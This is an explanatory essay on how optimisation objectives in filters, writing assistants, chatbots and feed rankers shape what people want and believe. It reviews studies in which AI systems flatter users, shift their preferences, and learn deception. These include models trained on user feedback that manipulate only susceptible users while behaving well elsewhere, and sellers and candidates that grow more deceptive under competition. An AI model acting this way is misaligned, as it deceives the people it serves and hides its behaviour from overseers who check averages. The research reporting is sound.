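Oh and colleagues also recorded how long each pair kept using the avatars. Participants had ten minutes to get to know each other and could switch to talking in person whenever both agreed. Enhancing the avatars' smiles made no significant difference to this time. A company that measured only time spent would have missed the improvement in mood. It might also have misinterpreted the times, since some pairs may have left early because they were getting on well and wanted to meet.

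In *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) used real faces instead of avatars. They recruited 31 single people, with an average age of 22, for video speed dates. Each person had up to four dates of four minutes. Participants had something to gain, because they had the option of getting in touch afterwards. Throughout each date, software subtly altered people's faces, including by raising or lowering the corners of their mouths. Across the four dates, it raised both smiles, lowered both, or raised one and lowered the other. As in the avatar study, participants saw only the other person, and they didn't know about the alteration until the researchers told them at the end.

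When the software increased a person's smile, their date thought that person was keener to see them again. On average, though, the change didn't make the person whose smile was increased significantly keener.

Participants were most attracted to each other when the software increased both people's smiles, significantly more than when it increased one and reduced the other. They also rated conversations as better when both smiles were altered in the same direction, even when both were reduced. Participants couldn't see their own altered faces, so those alterations must have affected them indirectly, presumably through the other person's responses. The effects also seem to have bypassed conscious judgement, since participants gave much the same answers about how much their date had smiled whichever way the software had altered the smile.

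The study covered 31 people and 60 dates and took many measurements, so it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the details. It does show that a small, unnoticed change to a face can shift what people believe about each other in an unscripted conversation. Arias-Sarah and colleagues call covert control by a third party the most dystopian use of such filters, and note that they studied this use.

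The same kind of change can harm people outside the conversation. Some of the researchers who ran the voice survey described below had earlier asked mock patients to call an emergency medical line, using software that made their voices sound more dominant. Doctors responded to these callers more urgently and attributed the urgency to the medical situation, not the voice. If a real caller did this, other patients might wait longer.

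### Who should know about an altered voice

People are more accepting of this than one might expect. Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier (2022), in *The shallow of your smile*, surveyed 303 mostly young, educated Westerners about an imaginary device that changes the emotion in a voice as someone speaks. Participants read short descriptions of possible uses and rated how acceptable each was, on a scale with a midpoint of 5.

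When everyone involved knew about the device, the average rating was 6.49. Uses that treated a problem averaged 6.7, and uses that enhanced an ordinary ability averaged 6.2. People were more comfortable with softening anger or anxiety than with adding a smile. They also preferred a device that changes how its user sounds to others over one that changes what its user hears. By that standard, a tool that calms the sister's voice at her request is more acceptable than one her brother uses to calm it at his end. OurFamilyWizard resembles the first tool because it edits a sender's draft, and BestInterest resembles the second because it edits what a recipient reads.

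Guerouaou and colleagues then told participants that the device would work better if its purpose were hidden, and asked whether hiding it was acceptable. Participants accepted a speaker hiding the purpose from listeners (an average rating of 6.08) but rejected hiding it from the speaker (3.3). Their answers were much the same whether they imagined themselves or a stranger using the device.

The speed-dating experiment combined both kinds of concealment, since neither person knew that either face was altered. The survey suggests that the part people would object to is having their own smile changed without their knowledge. But respondents were judging a short description of a fictional gadget, which makes hidden editing easy to approve of. Someone who has just learned that her date's warmth came partly from software may feel differently. Whether the concealment wrongs her is also a moral question,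 which we can't settle by averaging survey ratings.

### How to tell whether a change is faithful

People seem to want control over how they come across, so a designer who optimises for the user's intent needs a way to measure whether the system has respected it. There are at least five possible measures. The designer can check whether the altered version keeps the same meaning, the same tone or a recognisable style, ask the sender afterwards whether she approves, or ask the recipient what he understood and compare that with what she meant.

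On a bland message, such as a change of meeting time, these will usually agree. They come apart on the message from the start of the quarrel: "You never do anything for Mum and I'm sick of covering for you." Suppose that the sister has three possible rewrites:

- **Gentle:** "The weekends are getting hard for me. Could you take the next one?"
- **Formal:** "You have not contributed to Mum's care, and I am frustrated at having to compensate for your absence."
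- **Blunt:** "Sick of covering for you. You're doing next weekend."

The judgements below are only plausible guesses, since the outcome would depend on the two people.

| Measure | Gentle | Formal | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Poor: the accusation has gone and a request has appeared | Good | Fair: half of the complaint survives, with a new demand |
| Same tone | Poor | Fair: annoyed, but no longer furious | Good |
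| Recognisable style | Poor | Poor: it sounds like a letter from a manager | Good |
| Her approval the next morning | Probably good, if he said yes | Probably poor | Uncertain: she may wish she had been kinder |
| His understanding of her | He knows she wants a weekend off, but not that she's furious | He knows her complaint, but may take the coldness for contempt | He knows that she's furious and what she wants |

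A system that maximised the first measure would choose the formal version, which is probably the one she'd least like to have sent. The gentle version fails on meaning, tone and style, but she may be happiest with it.

Meaning, tone and style are the easiest to measure, because software can compare two texts without asking anyone, but the comparisons are rough. Malik and Awan tested MiniLM, a small model that represents what a text is about, and found that shuffling the words barely affected how well it identified authors. A measure this insensitive to word order might hardly distinguish "I'm sick of covering for you" from "you're sick of covering for me". To measure tone, Hohenstein and colleagues used a program that uses a dictionary of emotional words and some rules to score text from −1 to 1. That works well enough on average across hundreds of conversations, but it could easily misjudge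 one sarcastic message between siblings.

These comparisons also use the first draft as the standard, but the sender often opened the writing tool because she didn't like that draft. In a live call, a speaker's unaltered face or voice may also be misleading. Guerouaou and colleagues mention people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, who depend on an artificial voice and can't easily make it express emotion. Adding warmth to that voice may bring it closer to what the speaker feels.

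Asking the sender gets nearer to her intent, but the timing matters. If she's asked while she's still angry and in a hurry, her approval is little more than another accepted suggestion. By the next morning she knows how her brother reacted, so she may be judging the result and not the wording. She may also have mixed feelings about the text. In *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, wrote about something stressful, and GPT-4o rewrote each account in a more constructive way. Most participants felt less negative afterwards but found the new version less authentic and less their own. Some said it was closer to the person they hoped to be. These were private accounts with no recipient, but the sister could react the same way to the gentle message, admiring and approving it without believing that it says what she feels.

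Of the five, only the recipient's understanding depends on what is conveyed. The speed-dating experiment collected the answers needed to measure it in a simple way. Each person rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see the other again, and guessed the other's rating of them. If a woman's rating is 3 and her date guesses 5, his error is 2. A filter that makes her appear to smile more and moves his guess to 6 increases the error to 3. But if he had been shy and guessed 1, the same filter might have moved his guess closer to 3.

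This measure would flag the dating filter and the overly gentle rewrite, since both leave someone with a false idea of the other person's feelings. It would also flag the "lively conversation" agents that Aoyama and colleagues propose, which might score very well on number of replies but deliver everything with the same high enthusiasm, however strongly each person feels.

Senders don't always want to be fully understood. If the sister has decided to keep her anger to herself, the message has failed from her point of view if her brother detects it. The comparison should therefore cover only what she wanted him to know, which no one can work out from her draft. Before rewriting anything, the tool would have to ask her a question such as "Do you want him to know you're angry?" Her answer would rule out either the gentle version or the blunt one, and the designer could later check it against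 the brother's answer. Asking both of them is slow and intrusive, so a company could do it only for a small sample of messages and would have to rely on quicker, less intrusive measures for the rest.

A speaker on a live call cannot answer such a question before each smile. But she can choose a setting in advance and watch her altered face on the screen, which neither smile experiment allowed. If she sees that the software has made her look cheerful while she is telling her brother how tired she is, she can switch it off.

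## When the system changes what the user wants

The sister can choose a setting for her face only if she knows how she wants to come across, and software can affect what she wants. Someone who reads several calm rewrites of an angry message may be calmer by the end. Any system that people use repeatedly can therefore raise its score either by getting better at giving users what they want or by changing them to want something easier to provide. An *induced preference shift* is a change that a system causes in what its user wants.

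### Why planning ahead can make this pay

Suppose a video app's objective is minutes watched, and a user visits twice. She likes gardening and would watch 5 minutes of gardening videos on each visit. She would watch only 3 minutes of political arguments on the first visit, but she would develop a taste for them and watch 9 minutes on the second.

| Shown on both visits | First visit | Second visit | Total | Total if her tastes had stayed the same |
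|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Political arguments | 3 | 9 | 12 | 6 |

A system that plans for one visit at a time picks gardening, because 5 minutes is more than 3. One that plans for both visits picks politics, which loses 2 minutes on the first visit but gains 4 on the second. Each further visit adds another 4 minutes to the gain, while the loss stays at 2.

The app can learn to change her tastes without anyone programming it to. Many platforms use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries different actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. Her tastes affect how long she will watch, so the algorithm can learn that showing her political videos brings more reward later, even if nothing in it represents her tastes.

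Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a general version of this. They consider a person whose preferences the system can irreversibly change from one set to another. If the change leads to a higher average score from then on, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by causing it.

We can't tell from the arithmetic whether the change is bad for her. If the app had introduced her to piano lessons instead of political arguments, the table could be identical, and she might be grateful. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome.

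Planning less far ahead isn't a reliable fix either. Clickbait, another of their examples, gets a click today but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system that looks only one step ahead will keep showing it, while one that looks further ahead can learn not to. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

### Making predictions come true

This can happen even when the objective isn't engagement. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) analyses a platform that aims to predict people's behaviour accurately. The platform can improve its accuracy by building a better model or by pushing people towards doing what it has already predicted.

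In their invented example, a ride-sharing or social media company wants to sell an insurer predictions of how much drivers will use its app while driving. To demonstrate its accuracy, the company predicts the behaviour of a sample of drivers a week ahead. During that week, it adjusts their notifications to move each driver's app use towards the prediction. The insurer compares the predictions with what the drivers did and is impressed.

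Without any interference, the expected squared error for drivers of a given type is

$$\text{error} = \sigma^2 + \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how much individual drivers vary around their average. Bias is the true average minus the model's average prediction, and Var measures how much the prediction would vary if the company trained the model on different data. If the notifications change the drivers' average by $C$ and their variation to $\tilde\sigma^2$, the error becomes

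$$\text{error} = \tilde\sigma^2 + (C + \text{Bias})^2 + \text{Var}$$

Suppose these drivers check the app 8 times an hour on average, but the model predicts 12, so the bias is −4. With $\sigma^2 = 9$ and Var = 1, the error is 9 + 16 + 1 = 26. If extra notifications raise the drivers' average to 12 and leave their variation unchanged, the error falls to 9 + 0 + 1 = 10. The model has not improved, and the drivers are more dangerous because they check the app more often. When the insurer buys predictions for other drivers, who did not get the extra notifications, the error goes back to 26.

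Shmueli and Tafti say they offer no new evidence that any platform makes its predictions more accurate by changing people's behaviour. Doing so requires an algorithm that can act on people after it makes a prediction and before the prediction is checked. A model trained only on records of past clicks can't improve its accuracy this way, because those clicks have already happened.

### A simulated recommender

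In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a recommender would learn to shift users' preferences if doing so could increase engagement. They used simulated users because researchers can read their tastes directly. These users started with similar tastes and gradually adjusted them towards what they expected the recommender to offer, an assumption adapted from an economic model. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so the recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

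The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-run engagement. They also trained a long-run version that gave equal weight to engagement, how well the recommendations suited users' original tastes, and how well they suited the tastes users would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows the average results over a simulated user's whole series of choices.

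| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Immediate engagement | Long-run engagement | Long-run, all three measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but by their original tastes its users would have been marginally better off with no recommendations. It had changed their tastes and made them more alike. The recommender trained on immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree, so a system can shift preferences without planning ahead. The version with all three measures largely avoided the problem. It lost about 30% of engagement, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but a company might not accept.

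A real platform can't observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices and forecast how a new recommender would change them. The forecasts ranked the long-run systems correctly but overrated the one trained only on engagement, putting the sum of its three measures at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. A platform relying on such forecasts could identify the worse system and still underestimate the damage.

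This demonstration shows that a recommender can act on its incentive, but it does not estimate how often this happens. Carroll and colleagues chose the set-up so that the recommender would do so, and they acknowledge that not all real settings are like that.

### When the system has shaped the intent

A platform that optimises for the user's intent can still change what she wants. Suppose the video app stops counting minutes and instead asks the user before each visit what she wants to watch. On the second visit she asks for political arguments, but only because of what the app showed her on the first. The app supplies them and gets a perfect score for fidelity to her intent.

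A writing tool could do the same. "Make him understand how angry I am" is a hard request, and the sister may reject several attempts. "Ask him politely for a weekend off" is much easier. If the tool's first questions and suggestions lead her to adopt the second aim, its score will rise even though its writing hasn't improved. Popowski and colleagues saw how easily this might happen when a chatbot interviewed people about their ideal feed and they copied and pasted its suggestions.

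Philosophers disagree about when this kind of influence counts as manipulation, but even a harmless change in what the user wants makes the score harder to interpret. A close match between output and intent is good evidence that a system serves its user only if the intent didn't come from the system. To check this, a designer needs another version of the user's preferences to compare against.

### Whose preferences should count

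In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to choose which request to follow. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. She ends up content, though her earlier self might be horrified.

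The researchers describe the choice with a sum:

$$\text{total} = \sum_t R_\theta(a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is what the system does at step $t$, and $R_\theta(a_t)$ is how good someone in state of mind $\theta$ judges that action to be. Her state of mind includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Ordinary training methods leave $\theta$ out of the formula, as if people never changed. The judgements still come from people in some state of mind, and when and how the developer collects the data determines which one. For example, a platform that counts clicks as they happen uses the user's state of mind at each moment.

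Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. These six show the main alternatives:

| Preferences that count | Why they might | The cost |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | She is the one living through it | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those she had at the start | The system seems to have no reason to change them | She may be held to views she would have outgrown |
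| Those she would have had without the system | They leave room for ordinary changes of mind | The system can't help her improve on them |
| One set that the designer considers correct | It can leave out known errors and biases | The designer decides what is right for her |
| Every set she could come to have | No version of her ends up worse off | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |

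The other two objectives are to look only one step ahead, which permits clickbait, and to forbid any influence on the user's preferences, which may leave the system unable to do much.

Another of their examples gives numbers for the first three rows. A system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. The first is worth −100 to him, but it makes him a believer, and each one after that is worth 100. Showing him two is therefore worth 0 in total, the same as leaving him alone, and showing him three is worth 100. A system that counts his preferences at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that counts only his final preferences will convert him even if it plans a single step, because it values the first theory by the preferences he has after seeing it.

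Counting Bob's original preferences protects him only if he starts as a sceptic. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he later changes his mind, it will try to reverse the change.

A system scored on someone's original preferences can still have a reason to change them, as a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he won't pursue it without encouragement, and he would hate it if he became one. A system serving his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. Scoring the system on the preferences he would have had without it gives the same result, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

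The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A system may influence someone only if every version of her would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\text{system}) \geq EU_\theta(\text{nothing}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

$EU_\theta$ is the total value she can expect, as judged in state of mind $\theta$. A tool that corrects the spelling in the sister's message would probably pass, since she'd approve whether furious or calm. One that removes the anger might fail because she'd object when furious, and one that sharpens it might fail because she'd object when calm. In Bob's case only doing nothing passes. The researchers conclude that there may be no general solution, though they take some comfort that people manage to help one another without one.

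"Doing nothing" is also harder to define for a feed than for a writing tool. The 2022 simulation used random recommendations to represent having no recommender, but a random selection still reflects whatever people happen to post and influences its readers. For a writing tool, the obvious comparison is with someone writing the same thing without suggestions, which researchers can test in an experiment.

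### What suggestions do to a writer's opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The assistant used GPT-3, a language model now long out of date, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

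People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their posts as people who wrote without one. Saving effort doesn't fully explain this, because they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, and the effect was still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

Their opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The effects were small, at 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, but they came from a few minutes' writing. Most participants didn't notice the slant. Only 10% of those who probably agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those who probably disagreed.

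The researchers waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, in case stating a view beforehand made them stick to it. Those answers also differed depending on the assistant, by 14% of a standard deviation. If this reflects a change in how people remembered their earlier opinions, a platform that wants to use a user's original preferences as its baseline can't reliably recover them by asking her later what they were.

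The finding has held up on more divisive topics. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in a journal in March 2026, reports two further experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which people's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman of Cornell University worked on both the original study and the follow-up, so the replication is not fully independent.

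In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the influence might work by having 19 people write with a similar assistant, then interviewing them while replaying a recording of each session. Participants described starting to form a thought, pausing, and finding a finished sentence on the screen. They then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, rather than what they thought. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

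Participants nevertheless felt in control, because they could reject or edit anything. But they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic, as when a participant stopped to argue against it.

The researchers then reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person would write about it by 3.97, which would raise a 20% chance to about 50%. When Bhat and colleagues counted only words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, which would raise the same 20% chance to about 29%.

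Those figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. It continued whatever a person had already written, so someone who had begun a sentence about addiction was more likely to get suggestions about addiction. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because the original researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone.

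Researchers deliberately slanted the assistants in these experiments and did not train them to change minds. The results therefore show that suggestions can influence people, but not that a company's objective will produce a tool that steers them. They still matter for measuring intent, because if a tool asks the sister what she wants her brother to know only after she has read a few rewrites, those rewrites may have partly shaped her answer.

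### Assistants trained on approval

With chatbots, the objective is linked more directly to the influence. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues point out that this resembles counting someone's final preferences, since people judge an answer after it has influenced them. People can prefer an answer because it is right, but also because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or leaves out something unwelcome.

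OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Its tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A measure of approval was unlikely to reveal the fault, because users approved of the flattery.

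Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more extreme version with simulated users. Models trained to win good ratings learned to manipulate users who would reward manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a company that checked average behaviour might miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation but doesn't measure how many real people have experienced it.

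In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side were afterwards more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

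The same thing could easily happen to the sister. If she asks a chatbot whether she was right to send the furious message and it assures her that she was, she may no longer want to apologise. A tool that then helped her write a second furious message would be doing what she intended, and she'd probably give it a good rating. But the experiment measured what people were willing to do just after the conversation, so we can't conclude from it that she would still feel this way a week later.

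OpenAI's stated aim for ChatGPT at least refers to what people wanted when they arrived. But OpenAI monitors return visits, which happen after people have used ChatGPT, and flattery can increase those too.

### The evidence from real feeds

The case that deployed feeds shift preferences because doing so raises their scores is much weaker. In their 2022 simulation paper, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured the extent of unwanted or manipulative shifts in practice. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues was a single snapshot, so it couldn't show whether readers changed lastingly or whether such a change raised the ranking system's scores.

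X's published formula also gives less reason for concern than the simulated recommender does. It scores each post separately by adding up the predicted reactions to it, so it doesn't plan a sequence of posts that would change someone's tastes. But if engineers keep whichever weights bring more people back the following month, they may unknowingly select a formula that shifts preferences.

Usage data alone can't show whether a platform has changed its users' tastes or learned more about them, because the two can look the same. The extra viewing that followed the Chinese platform's bedtime reminders could look like a new taste for celebrities, though Luo and colleagues attributed it to the system discovering a taste users already had.

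An experiment could separate the two explanations. A platform would randomly assign some users to a ranking system that plans for long-run engagement and others to one that doesn't. After several months, it would show both groups the same random selection of posts. The two groups should choose similar posts if the first system had only learned more about its users, and different posts if it had changed their tastes. The platform would then have to ask users which tastes they were glad to have, and preferably compare their answers with ones they gave before the experiment.

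## What each objective does to speakers, norms and groups

When a system changes what one person wants, it also affects the people who read what she writes next. Suppose the sister in the weekend quarrel posts twice in the family group. Her gentle message gets one thumbs-up, and her furious one gets thirty replies. She may decide that people listen only when she shouts. Her cousins, who see the furious post at the top of their feeds for two days, may decide that this is how the family talks and start writing the same way.

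On a large platform, the same thing can happen in a loop:

1. The ranking system shows some kinds of post to more people because it predicts more engagement with them.
2. People who want an audience write more posts of those kinds.
3. Readers judge what is normal from the posts they see, although these aren't a fair sample of what people write.
4. The new posts, and people's reactions to them, become training data for the ranking system.

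To see how this can build up, let $s$ be the share of posts that are angry, and suppose the system is $k$ times as likely to show an angry post as a calm one. The share of angry posts in people's feeds is then

$$\text{seen} = \frac{ks}{ks + (1-s)}$$

If 10% of posts are angry and $k$ is 2, about 18% of the posts people see are angry. Now suppose writers imitate what they see in their feeds, so that in each round the share of angry posts moves a quarter of the way towards the share people saw in the previous round.

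| Round | Angry posts written | Angry posts seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 2 | 12% | 22% |
| 3 | 14% | 25% |
| 4 | 17% | 29% |

By the fourth round, people write angry posts almost as often as they saw them in the first round, although the ranking formula hasn't changed. If writers didn't adapt, angry posts would stay at 18% of the feed.

Most experiments measure only the immediate effects of changing a feed, before speakers adapt. A researcher who changes the feeds of a few thousand people can measure what they see and how they respond, but millions of others go on writing as before. Evidence of how speakers adapt has to come mainly from changes a platform made for everyone at once.

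### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made such a change in 2018. Mosseri (2018), who then ran the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would give people more opportunities to interact with those they cared about. The ranking already took account of how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post, and would now also favour posts that started conversations.

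Facebook also had a business reason. Metz, citing internal documents in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports that users were liking, commenting and resharing less in late 2017. That December, the company quickly drew up plans for a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which gave points to each kind of interaction.

Facebook gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment, and 30 for a substantial comment, according to documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. It adjusted these points for how closely the people were connected. Before that adjustment, 100 substantial comments counted as much as 3,000 likes.

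*It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes an email that Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, sent to a senior Facebook official in autumn 2018. Peretti wrote that the most divisive posts were going viral, which gave publishers a reason to produce more of them. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. It got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's news videos and articles about self-care and animals had trouble reaching people.

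Facebook's staff heard similar complaints from political parties. According to an internal report from 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. The company's data scientists also found that misinformation and toxic or violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

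In 2020 Facebook stopped boosting posts about civic matters and health based on how far it expected reshares to spread them. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, didn't want to extend the change to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce MSI. The company cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero that September, and in 2021 it said it would rely less on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

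In response to the 2021 reporting, Facebook said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That may well be true, but Peretti's complaint was narrower, that the change gave publishers a reason to produce divisive posts.

The publishers and parties who made that complaint had a motive to blame Facebook for their own choices, and nobody could compare them with similar organisations still posting under the old ranking. But they were describing how they decided what to post, which an outside researcher can rarely observe.

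Facebook's stated aim was close to an intent objective, since many people use the service to keep up with friends. But the company then measured success by counting interactions, and arguments among strangers also produce many of them. Gizmodo describes a leaked note in which an employee accepted that people use Facebook less whenever the company switches ranking off, but argued that the extra use with ranking on comes with a worse experience overall.

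### When a language model writes for an audience

A language model can learn during training what kind of post succeeds, which may take a publisher months. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models acting as sellers, election candidates and social media influencers to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. The models became more successful and less honest.

| Setting | Gain | What rose with it |
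|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. The training rewarded whatever the audience liked, which worked against that instruction.

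The percentages are relative, so they don't show how common the bad behaviour was. A rise of 188.6% could mean going from 2% of posts to about 6%, or from 20% to about 58%. Simulated audiences may also be easier to fool than real people, who can check a claim, return a product or warn their friends. The experiment shows that competition for approval can train a model to be dishonest, but not how much dishonesty would result on a real platform.

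The sales result also matters for intent objectives, because following the sender's intent doesn't protect the recipient from deception. A seller who wants more sales gets what he intended from a model that exaggerates, at least until customers find out.

### How an engagement feed affects people's sense of what is normal

Readers can get a false idea of a community even if nobody in it changes how they write. William Brady and colleagues tested this with an experiment on Bluesky. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) and Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describe the experiment. The researchers randomly gave 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans one of three custom feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted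 engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, which they called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

The researchers also analysed about 20 million Bluesky posts. Nearly a quarter were political and 6% were toxic. According to Northwestern University, the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the newest-first feed. Kellogg Insight reports a 57.3% rise in political posts after the election, so the 80% figure may be for outrage.

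Participants with the engagement feed overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, but in a direction the researchers hadn't expected. According to Kellogg Insight, they thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it really was. Brady suggests that they saw people fighting with toxic posters and took the fights as a sign of disapproval. (Northwestern University describes the error the other way round, but that would hardly have surprised researchers who had expected engagement feeds to make extreme behaviour look acceptable.)

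*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four further studies, with 7,295 participants, in a simulated social network. Ranking by engagement again showed people an unrepresentative share of moral and emotional posts, and they misjudged the norm. So readers draw conclusions from a skewed sample, but seeing more hostility doesn't always make them think it is acceptable. For example, if most of the replies to the sister's post are relatives telling her off, her cousins may learn not to shout.

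The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic or outraged posts, because a small number of users write and react to most of them. This is consistent with what happened to BuzzFeed, because a publisher's income depends on reaching people, which gives it a much stronger reason to adapt than an ordinary user has.

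Participants with the diversified feed saw less toxic content than those with the engagement feed and judged more accurately how acceptable others found it. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more. It is less clear why the feed worked, because descriptions of it differ. According to Kellogg Insight, it only turned down overamplified accounts and made no judgement about content. According to Northwestern University, it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If Northwestern's description is right, the researchers partly built the reduction in toxicity into the design. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may differ on other platforms.

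### Whether hostile posts make people dislike the other side

*Affective polarization* is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Political scientists often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile posts make people colder towards the other party. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X completed a ten-day study with a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. A political post counted as hostile if a language model found at least four of eight features in it, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

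The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts that matched participants' own politics. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered feed.

| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
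| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The researchers equate the changes in warmth to about three years of rising polarization in the United States. That comparison makes two degrees out of a hundred sound larger, and the margin of error is wide. For the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the true effect could plausibly be from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The differences in anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment.

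Hostile posts didn't get more engagement than milder political posts, but political posts as a whole got more than other posts. An engagement ranking could therefore spread hostility just by favouring political posts. Piccardi and colleagues' 2024 paper reports no significant effect on time spent or likes, but The Decoder's article on the study reports that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

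### Why switching off the algorithm may change little

Piccardi and colleagues altered one kind of content, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's whole ranking system as of summer 2023. The researchers randomly assigned people to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Because 76% had previously used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

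The table gives the differences from people who stayed on their original feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
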